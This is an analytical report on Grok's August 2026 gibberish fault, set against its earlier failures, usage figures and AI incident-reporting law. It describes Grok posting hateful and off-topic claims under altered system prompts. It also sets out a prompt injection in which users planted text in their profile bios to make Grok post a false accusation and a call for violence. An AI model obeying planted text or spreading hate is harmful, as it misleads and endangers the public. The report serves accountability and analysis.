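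The release could have contributed indirectly if, for example, xAI had moved machines or traffic to make room for the new model. Anthropic's routing error became much worse after a routine traffic change of this kind, but there is no evidence that this happened at xAI. Bell reported that several AI companies had problems at around the same time on 3 September, but nothing connects that outage with the gibberish. Until xAI's records show that the bad replies came from Grok 4.6 or from machines changed for its release, it is best to treat the one-week gap between the release and the gibberish as a coincidence.

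## How does this differ from Grok's earlier failures?

Most of Grok's other well-known failures produced fluent text or realistic images, and they had different causes. In 2025, changed instructions made it ignore certain sources, bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies and, by xAI's account, praise Hitler. The following winter, weak safeguards let people make sexualised images of others. A week before the gibberish, users tricked Grok into posting offensive claims. Two weeks after the gibberish, an outage left many people without answers.

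The offensive posts of May 2025, July 2025 and August 2026 came from the @grok account on X, while the gibberish seemed to affect only grok.com, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's report. Сизов adds that refreshing often brought back normal answers. A bad line in the system prompt would remain after a refresh, so this is further evidence that the gibberish had another cause.

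### Changed instructions in February and May 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok said it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An answer written under this instruction could look normal because the reader would not know which sources were missing.

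Igor Babuschkin of xAI confirmed the instruction and blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. News reports describe the block as brief but don't give its length in hours. Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should", since users could read the prompt. Being able to read it did help users find the line, but by then an employee had already added it to a live product without approval.

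The failure of 14 May was much easier to notice. People who asked the @grok account about baseball or the streaming service HBO Max got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that South African courts have called imagined. One reply gave a baseball player's statistics and then turned to attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* A reply to a question about a pitcher's pay did not mention baseball.

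The replies stopped within hours. Late on Thursday, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. 404 Media described replies that went on all afternoon, so the instruction was probably active for longer than the few hours in which it drew attention. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

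xAI did not name the person who made the change or publish the altered text, and outsiders were less sure who had made the change than how. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it was probably made through the system prompt, because Grok had raised the subject in answer to unrelated questions. A careful change to the model's weights would have affected only answers to related questions and taken far longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but added that badly done fine-tuning can make a model overuse a newly learned pattern.

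Grok's quick return to normal suggests that the prompt was the cause, since an operator can delete a line of text in seconds. State of Digital Publishing describes a more direct test, in which researchers put a similar instruction before ordinary questions and got the same kind of off-topic replies. The test shows that such an instruction is enough to cause the behaviour, but not that xAI's prompt contained those words.

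xAI blamed the same change for a reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. That explanation is harder to accept without the altered text, because an instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect answers about the Holocaust.

### The praise for Hitler in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the @grok account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the account's replies that evening and published an explanation three days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

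According to xAI, an update to an "upstream code path" went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Upstream code runs earlier in a process, in this case probably while the software assembles the model's input. The update restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific (6 p.m. Eastern) on 8 July. This fits Czopek's report that the account was calling its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" at around that time.

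xAI's engineers then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which one causes a behaviour. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to match it. xAI called the incident isolated and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Yet by the company's own account, this was the third time in five months that faulty instructions had changed Grok's answers.

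Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, suspected a change in training instead. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Messing said that if one line in a prompt had been the only protection against hateful output, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing argued that developers should prevent such output with a separate filter or through post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour.

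Messing was speaking before xAI published its account, about a public instruction that xAI had added over the 4 July weekend and deleted after the incident. It told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were already complaining of a political shift by the morning of 8 July. xAI later blamed different, retired instructions, which may have had a stronger effect.

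The sudden start of the behaviour supports xAI's explanation. Its end is weaker evidence, because xAI changed several things at almost the same time. It removed the old instructions and the public line, announced a block to stop hate speech before Grok posts it, and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Any of these could have helped. The published excerpts of xAI's statement include no results from the ablations, such as how often the same posts drew hateful replies with and without the three lines.

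Training and instructions could both have contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models first learn from unfiltered online data, and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. Messing's criticism of the training applies even if xAI was right that the three lines triggered the posts, because a model with better post-training should have refused to praise Hitler when its prompt asked only for an engaging, human tone.

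### Text planted in user profiles

On 11 August 2026, eight days before the first dated complaints of gibberish, users got the @grok account to post a false criminal accusation against Musk and a call for violence against him. IBTimes UK reported on 15 August that the users had written the text in their profile biographies and then asked Grok to repeat it.

The profile trick worked because a language model can't reliably tell its instructions from other text in its input. It was a simple form of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text where a model will read it, hoping the model will act on it. The model copied words as its users had asked, and nothing stopped the result from being posted under Grok's name.

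IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the explanation, a "prompt-injection glitch", came from the chatbot itself. As with the suspension of August 2025, the chatbot's reply is not evidence that anyone at xAI had investigated. This explanation is at least plausible, because it matches what users said they had done. It is not known how long the trick kept working.

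Musk has also blamed users for Grok's behaviour. After the Hitler posts, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". When Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly in November 2025, he blamed "adversarial prompting", according to the Daily Dot. Messing accepted that manipulation partly explained the July posts but doubted that it explained all of them, and some of the Nazi references had appeared without prompting.

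### Sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images, some of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of illegal images of children at 23,000 or more. The system didn't have to malfunction for this to happen, because it was doing what people asked.

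Musk at first joined in by having Grok make a joke image of himself, then warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences, according to Masnick and Bode of Techdirt. X repeated the warning in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company restricted the feature to paying users but did not remove it, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

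Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by October Ofcom was preparing to decide whether X had broken the law. The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. A European Commission investigation was still open in December.

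Yildirim counted at least three class actions. A proposed class action followed in August, alleging that xAI had trained Grok on abuse images. xAI sued two of its users, but critics say users were not solely responsible. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", and notes that X's three annual risk reports to the EU did not mention Grok.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

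Complaints about the September outage began at about 9 a.m. Eastern time and had passed 1,000 by the time McNeal reported on it 81 minutes later. They came from cities across the United States, most of all New York and Atlanta. xAI later apologised, but neither McNeal nor the other coverage cited here gives a definite end time. An outage and a gibberish fault can both start in the machines that run a model, but an outage is much easier to detect.

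| Date | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An instruction to ignore certain sources | "Briefly" | A named xAI co-founder |
| 14 May 2025 | An instruction about South Africa | Several hours | xAI |
| 7–8 July 2025 | A code update that restored old instructions | 16 hours | xAI, after experiments |
| Winter of 2025–26 | Weak safeguards on image editing | Weeks at its height, with explicit material still reported in June | X and Musk, who blamed users |
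| 11 August 2026 | Offensive text copied from user profiles | Unknown | The chatbot |
| 19–20 August 2026 | Gibberish, probably from the serving system | About two days on record | The @grok account, author unknown |
| 3 September 2026 | Loss of service | Unknown | xAI |

### Why fluent failures do more harm

Gibberish is unlikely to mislead anyone. The user loses a little time asking again or switching to another chatbot. Gibberish could do more damage in a program that uses Grok's output automatically, but no such case is known from August 2026.

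A false answer in good English can mislead people who have no reason to check it. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) found more than 7.1 million posts on X that prompted the @grok account during the last seven days of August 2025. Grok most often supplied information, but people also used it to settle arguments about facts. If 1 in 1,000 of those posts had drawn a convincing false reply, Grok would have posted about 7,000 that week, each visible to anyone who read the thread.

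Two changes to Grok's instructions in early 2025 differed in how easy they were to notice. In May, Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, and X users noticed almost at once. Platformer argued that the attempt backfired because the replies were irrelevant, and expected later interventions to be subtler. The February change was already subtler because it removed sources from answers that could otherwise seem reasonable. Users found it by asking Grok about its reasoning, which few people do after a normal answer.

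However, an output can cause harm when nobody believes it or when it is in plain view. A sexualised image can hurt the person in it even if every viewer knows that it is fake. The Hitler posts were public and obvious, but they still exposed readers to hate speech.

The cause also determines which remedy would work. Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders spot a line like the one from February. It probably would not have revealed the instructions that xAI blamed in July, because a code update added those separately. It also can't reveal a broken chip or sampling program. Blocking a feature can stop people from making abusive images but would not fix gibberish.

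A fault that produces gibberish can also produce fluent errors, which are harder to notice. If Grok's fault varied in severity, some users may have received fluent but wrong answers on the same days and not complained. There is no evidence that this happened, but counting complaints about gibberish would not rule it out.

### Do the failures have a common cause?

The three incidents of 2025 are the best evidence that xAI was careless, because its own explanations describe similar weaknesses. In February an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May someone bypassed code review. xAI then promised stricter checks, but less than eight weeks later an update put retired instructions into a live product. Riedl had said in May that if secret instructions were the cause, xAI had released them without enough testing. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* concluded that developers need strict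 procedures for making changes and testing the results.

The monitoring xAI promised in May did not prevent a long delay in July either. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the instructions stayed active until about 3 p.m. If the company meant Pacific time, it took at least three hours to shut them off after noticing the problem. Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

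These incidents and the gibberish had different technical faults, but they may share a cause if xAI skipped gradual releases for both prompts and serving software. A gradual release would have a good chance of exposing a prompt that brings South Africa into questions about baseball, and it could also catch an update that makes answers incoherent.

But better release checks would not have prevented all of these failures. Requiring a second person's approval could have stopped the February change. The image affair was partly a decision about what to allow, since xAI kept the feature for paying users after the harm was public. A defective chip can pass every test and fail months later, and preventing an outage may require spare capacity more than better testing. The size of the safety team is weak evidence about the gibberish, because that team worked to prevent major harms, while other engineers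 would normally maintain the serving software. Staff departures could have weakened any of these teams, but no evidence links them to a particular failure.

Other companies have had similar problems. In April 2025 a silent update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which Platformer compared with Grok's trouble in May. The US Government Accountability Office found that investigators could get past the safeguards of four major AI platforms (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Prompt injection is also a general weakness. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, a report of an attack that extracted users' chats, argues that the root cause of prompt injection cannot be fixed within language models, so developers have to build barriers around them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu have all had serving faults that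 produced garbled or nonsensical text.

Counting scandals may also exaggerate the difference between xAI and its rivals, because the @grok account answers in public, where anyone can save a bad reply, while most chatbots answer in private. But xAI chose to have Grok answer in public, and a public account that answers a million posts a day needs stronger checks than a private assistant.

There is good evidence that xAI was careless with its prompt changes in 2025 and with its image safeguards, but the gibberish adds little to it, because careful companies have serving faults too. If someone thinks xAI is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that careless companies have such faults one and a half times as often, learning of the gibberish should raise their estimate that xAI is careless only from 50 to 60 per cent. A record showing that xAI had released a change to its serving software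 without testing it, or had ignored a failed test, would be much stronger evidence.

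## Was Grok already struggling, as Gizmodo said?

Grok was already struggling in several respects. It had few paying customers and was losing app users by the spring of 2026, months before Gizmodo wrote that the gibberish had made it "even less useful than usual". But Gizmodo misdescribed two of its figures in ways that made Grok look worse, and xAI's newest model was close to the best available on several tests that August. Satisfaction, use, payment and technical ability therefore need separate evidence.

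### How satisfied were users?

Gizmodo wrote that a YouGov poll in the UK had put Grok at "24.6% positive", ahead of only Apple's assistant Siri, at 23.7 per cent. Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* explains that YouGov asked current and former users of each tool whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied, then subtracted the dissatisfied share from the satisfied share. The figures are therefore net scores, not shares of positive answers. A score of 24.6 could mean that 50 per cent were satisfied, 25.4 per cent were dissatisfied and the rest had no strong view, or that 62.3 per cent were satisfied and 37.7 per cent were dissatisfied.

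Grok still scored badly compared with Claude (56.2), Gemini (46.5) and ChatGPT (46.0). YouGov collected the answers from 1 March to 31 July 2026, so the gibberish cannot have affected them.

Grok was also "second-worst" only in the sense that it came ninth in a published top ten. YouGov (2026) tracks 18 AI brands in the UK and left five, such as image generators, out of its ranking of the assistants people prefer. If it left the same five out of its satisfaction ranking, three assistants are missing from the published list and may have scored below Grok. Meta AI made the top ten for preference but not for satisfaction. The preference ranking is based on at least 6,740 UK AI users, but fewer people must have rated Grok, because only those who had used it could rate it.

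Former users pulled Grok's score down. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that they gave Grok a net score of -4.7, and that current users scored it 62.4 points higher, which makes 57.7. If the overall score simply pools the two groups, about 53 per cent of the people who rated Grok had stopped using it. Most current users seem to have been fairly content, but people who dislike a product tend to leave it, so we would expect a high score from those who stay. The gap was even wider for ChatGPT.

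An American survey found a much smaller difference between Grok and its rivals. *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026) reports scores from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which rates products from 0 to 100. Grok got 71, against 73 for ChatGPT and Claude and 76 for Gemini. The survey had 2,711 respondents across all platforms in March 2026, so a two-point gap could be due to chance. YouGov's scale runs from -100 to 100, which makes differences larger, but that alone does not explain why Grok trailed ChatGPT by 21 points in the UK.

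In July, YouGov gave Grok a net impression score of -22.4 among UK adults, whether or not they had used it, against an average of -1.2 for AI companies. The score measures reputation, which Grok's earlier scandals had probably damaged, and is weak evidence of how well the chatbot answers questions.

### Was Grok losing users?

Gizmodo cited unnamed reports that Grok was "shedding users", but figures from SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing seem to contradict this. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the month to 31 March 2026, up 31 per cent from about 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

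Grok's usage fell soon afterwards, according to outside estimates. JFeed, citing Forbes and the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reported that app use and website visits both fell from March to April. Barchart cited the research firm Sensor Tower, which found fewer monthly users in April and May than in the previous quarter, and 22 per cent fewer downloads than a year earlier.

The fall followed a steep rise. In *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, Kantrowitz (2026) used data from the analytics firm Apptopia to show that Grok had become the third most used chatbot app in the United States by January 2026.

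| What the figure counts | Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users | Kantrowitz | January 2025 to January 2026 | 1.6% to 15.2% |
| Monthly users of Grok features, including on X | EconoTimes | End of 2025 to 31 March 2026 | 89 million to 117 million |
| Daily users of Grok's mobile apps | JFeed | March to April 2026 | 13.9 million to 12.2 million |
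| Daily visits to Grok's website | JFeed | March to April 2026 | 10.5 million to 9.3 million |
| Monthly users, Sensor Tower estimate | Barchart | First quarter to April–May 2026 | Down 5% |

The growth and the decline can both be real, because SpaceX's count stops on 31 March and the outside estimates cover the period after that. The figures also measure different things, since SpaceX's total includes people who use Grok inside X.

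SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines a monthly active user as someone with a registered account who used Grok or X at least once in 30 days, through a browser or a mobile app. SpaceX then identified those who had used Grok's features by where their requests to its servers came from. Someone who tried Grok once on X that month therefore counts as much as someone who used grok.com every day. The count excludes drivers who talk to Grok only in a Tesla and developers who use it only through the API.

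X gives Grok a large audience that doesn't have to install another app, and SpaceX calls X a "distribution and data engine" for its AI products. Suppose 100 million people use Grok on X and another 20 million use its own apps and website. If the number on X rises by 10 per cent and the number elsewhere falls by 12 per cent, the total grows from 120 million to 127.6 million, but Similarweb's figures would show only the fall.

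SpaceX put the combined users of X and Grok at about 550 million in March, of whom 117 million, or about 21 per cent, used Grok's features. Social Media Today called this the share of X users, which isn't quite right, because the 550 million includes people who use only Grok. The publication gave the December total as 520 million, of whom about 17 per cent used Grok. If that share had stayed the same, only 94 million people would have used Grok in March, so most of the growth came from a larger share of users trying it, not from a larger audience. The filing's totals don't show how many Grok users came back every day.

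Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), which doesn't depend on the company's records, found in February that 8 per cent of US adults had ever used Grok, against 44 per cent for ChatGPT, 24 per cent for Gemini and 6 per cent for Claude. Grok was a minor chatbot in the United States, but it did have users, despite Gizmodo's joke that they "may theoretically exist".

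The decline may not have continued at the April rate. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) said Grok's growth had "largely stalled" while Gemini and Claude gained quickly, but warned that comparisons were imperfect because companies counted differently.

### How many people paid?

Gizmodo wrote that Grok had convinced only a "miniscule number of users" to pay, and gave a figure of 0.174 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. JFeed reported that the research firm Recon Analytics had polled more than 260,000 Americans, and that 0.174 per cent of all respondents, most of whom had probably never used Grok, paid for it. If 8 per cent of American adults use Grok, as Pew found, and 0.174 per cent pay for it, then about 2.2 per cent of its users pay, more than twelve times the rate that Gizmodo's wording implies.

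SpaceX's worldwide numbers are similar. Fortune (2026) reported 1.9 million paid subscribers to the three SuperGrok plans, which is 1.6 per cent of the 117 million people who used Grok's features. It put the share of ChatGPT users who paid at roughly 5 per cent in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because many of the 117 million used it as a feature of a social network, whereas ChatGPT users chose to open a chatbot. The 1.9 million also leaves out people who get more access to Grok through a subscription to X.

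Many subscribers may have used Grok in addition to another AI service. YipitData analysed receipts from 9,688 Americans who paid for SuperGrok between August 2025 and August 2026, and found that 52.7 per cent had also paid for another AI service in that period. ChatGPT was among the services paid for by 36.7 per cent of them, while only 4.9 per cent of people who paid for ChatGPT had also paid for SuperGrok. The receipts don't show which service people used most, or whether they held both subscriptions in the same month.

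Grok was weak among businesses too. Fortune cited the spending tracker Ramp, which put xAI's adoption by businesses at 3 per cent.

Gizmodo's claim that Grok was failing to generate revenue is harder to check because SpaceX combines Grok's revenue with that of other businesses. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives the AI segment's revenue as $2.56 billion in the second quarter and $7.56 billion in the third, but the segment also includes X and the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. If all 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers had paid the standard price of $30 a month, they would have brought in about $170 million a quarter, or 7 per cent of the segment's second-quarter revenue. The true figure depends on how many had cheaper or more expensive plans.

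Some of the leasing income may be a sign of Grok's weakness. Cory Johnson, chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, argued that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed in a competitive market, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). This was one analyst's opinion, given two weeks before the gibberish responses.

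### How good were the models?

"Less useful than usual" was a poor description of Grok's technical ability in August. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August with a chart that gave the model 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks. That score was five points above Grok 4.5, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The individual results were more mixed. Grok 4.6 led on three of the ten measures in xAI's table, counting the index: two tests of office work and one of legal work. On the legal test it scored 15.8 per cent, against 11.3 for Fable 5 and 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, with 65.9 per cent against 73. It was well behind both rivals on Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, with 26 per cent against about 34. xAI chose which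 tests to show and took its rivals' scores from their own documents or from public leaderboards.

Such scores measure how a model performs when it is running properly, not whether the serving system delivers its answers intact. People who chatted with Grok that week may also have been using an older model. A free-plan user's complaint could therefore be justified even if the record score on an office-work test is accurate.

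Grok soon fell behind the leading models, at least in Musk's judgement. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, IBTimes UK reported. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The admission deserves more weight than the forecast because owners rarely play down their own products, but Musk compared Grok with only one rival and cited no test.

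### Departures and Musk's remarks

Musk had made a similar admission in private three months earlier. On or around 15 August, days before the first dated complaints of gibberish, he told staff at Cursor, a coding company newly bought by xAI, that xAI had "fallen behind" and needed to catch up. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) took this account from The Information, a technology news site that relied on five anonymous insiders. The remark does not necessarily conflict with a chart that put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's model. Musk was reportedly contrasting xAI with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant in their markets, and one good set of test scores does not give a company a leading share of customers.

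In March, Musk wrote publicly that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that the company was rebuilding from the foundations. Pearl also cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's staff often used Claude for coding. That was before Grok 4.5 and 4.6, so it is evidence about the models of early 2026, not August.

xAI was losing staff at the same time. At least 50 researchers and engineers had left since SpaceX bought the company in February, among them leaders of its work on coding, voice and world models (systems that learn to simulate an environment), according to The American Bazaar, which also relied on The Information. Without the size of the teams or the number of new recruits, it is hard to tell how much this weakened xAI. The Information separately counted 45 departures from Cursor since April, yet Cursor's total headcount had recently grown.

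There is no evidence that the departures caused the gibberish. The American Bazaar mentioned both in the same article but did not connect them. The leaders it described worked on products and models, whereas the fault was probably in the serving system.

### Did the gibberish drive users away?

No known measurement shows how the fault affected the use of Grok. YouGov's survey ended on 31 July, and YipitData's receipts stop on 17 August, two days before the first dated complaints. SpaceX's third-quarter results cover the weeks of the fault, but Gerut's report on them gives no user count for Grok. The stalled growth that International Business Times described in December could have many causes, and app use was already falling in April.

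The effect may also have been too small to see. Suppose 1 per cent of visitors to Grok's website got gibberish, one in ten of them never came back, and those people had visited as often as everyone else. At April's level of 9.3 million visits a day, the site would have lost about 9,300 daily visits, compared with the ordinary decline of 1.2 million from March to April.

A rough test of whether the gibberish drove people away would be to compare daily traffic to grok.com before and after 19 August with use of Grok on X, which seemed to be free of the fault. A sharp drop on grok.com alone would suggest that the gibberish did drive people away. The comparison would have to end before 3 September, when the outage gave users another reason to leave.

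## Was this an AI incident that anyone had to report?

Almost certainly no one had to report the gibberish. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists it as an AI incident in its public monitor, but a listing creates no legal duty. The reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union are meant for much more serious events, and New York's was not yet in force in August 2026.

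### The entry in the OECD's monitor

The OECD entry lists the harm type as "Psychological". Its stated reasoning is that the malfunction caused harm through "user confusion and disruption of service", which it classes as "harm to communities/users". The entry labels its summary and reasoning as AI-generated, and carries a notice that the monitor's information should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

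The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor produces such entries. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and another model uses the top three articles to write the summary and choose the harm type. The OECD does not verify the articles. The entry's statement that the fault had "since been resolved" may therefore rest only on press reports of the @grok reply, which had called the glitch temporary.

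The entry's reasoning fits the OECD's own definitions poorly. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
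- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of the harms listed in the definition. The list has no category for harm to users, and it treats psychological harm as harm to health, not to communities. The entry also rejects the label "hazard" because the problem had already occurred. But an incident differs from a hazard in whether the harm has occurred, so a malfunction that hurts nobody can still be a hazard.

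On a literal reading, the gibberish could count as an incident. Only a "serious" incident has to involve serious harm, so a small loss could be enough for an ordinary one. Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property, and someone who paid $10 for a month of Grok and could not use it for two days lost about 65 cents' worth of service. They also count people with an activity in common as a community, which could describe Grok's users.

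On that reading, though, every outage of a paid chatbot would be an AI incident. The definition mentions disruption only for critical infrastructure, and that limit would serve little purpose if any lost service counted. Confusion that ends when the user closes the page is also not an injury to mental health in any ordinary sense. The gibberish was therefore a hazard at most, and only if the same fault could have reached a product where nonsense does harm.

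### California and New York

The reporting duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, before the gibberish appeared. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

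Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk

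A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

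The gibberish meets none of these tests. The closest is "loss of control", which the law does not define. A company whose chatbot writes gibberish has lost control of it in a loose sense, but the law also requires a death or an injury, and there are no reports of either. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events".

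Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, but they must explain on the form why it qualifies, and a Grok user would have had no reason to give. If xAI had filed a report anyway, outsiders might never have learned of it, because the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined information.

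New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than four months after the gibberish. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the act's text, defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law, so the same fault in January 2027 would not qualify either.

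New York's rule differs from California's mainly in its deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours, which can start when they learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's rule applies only once an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Engineers can spend weeks looking for the cause of a serving fault, so the earlier start could matter. Under New York's rule, a company could not wait for a full diagnosis if it already had good reason to believe that a fault had led to a reportable death.

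New York's new AI office may also consider additional reporting requirements. These could conceivably cover lesser faults, but one example the law gives is follow-up information after a critical incident.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Perset and Aranda reproduce the definition from the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. It covers "any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

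- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The gibberish easily meets the first half of this definition. According to DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as, roughly, an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A chatbot that answers a request for a PDF with incoherent text has deviated from its normal performance. But the gibberish does not meet the second half, because no known reply led to any of the four outcomes. The fundamental rights outcome is the easiest to meet, since the breach does not have to be serious. Grok's sexualised images of real people come much closer to meeting it than the gibberish does.

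The main reporting duty, in Article 73 of the Act, falls only on providers of "high-risk" systems, as the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notes. It was due to start in August 2026, but amendments published on 24 July postponed the rules that classify and govern those systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, including their safety components. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. A chatbot for general questions would not normally be in either group.

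The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, were more likely to cover Grok in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Even if a Grok model is in that class, xAI would have had to report the gibberish responses only if they amounted to a serious incident.

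### The same fault in a chat, a car and an agent

These laws depend mainly on the harm, so the same broken sampling code could be trivial in one product and reportable in another.

A chat user who sees nonsense can ask again. Gibberish would cause serious harm only in unusual circumstances, such as when someone asks what to do about a poisoning and loses vital minutes. The EU definition includes indirect harm, so it could cover a death caused by that delay.

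In a car, a voice assistant might read the gibberish aloud. When Tesla introduced Grok to its cars, Grok could not control the vehicle, so the main danger would be a distracted driver. If the driver crashed and broke an arm, the event would be an incident under the OECD's definition. A single injury could also be enough in California, but only if a court accepted that gibberish from an assistant was a "loss of control" of the model.

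An agent is a program that uses a model's output to take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Complete word salad might do little harm in an agent, because most strings of random words are not valid commands and the computer would return an error. A milder fault could be worse because it could produce a valid command that does the wrong thing. For example, if an agent is supposed to delete the folder "project/old" but the sampling code ends the command too early, the agent would delete "project" instead, and nobody may notice until the files are gone.

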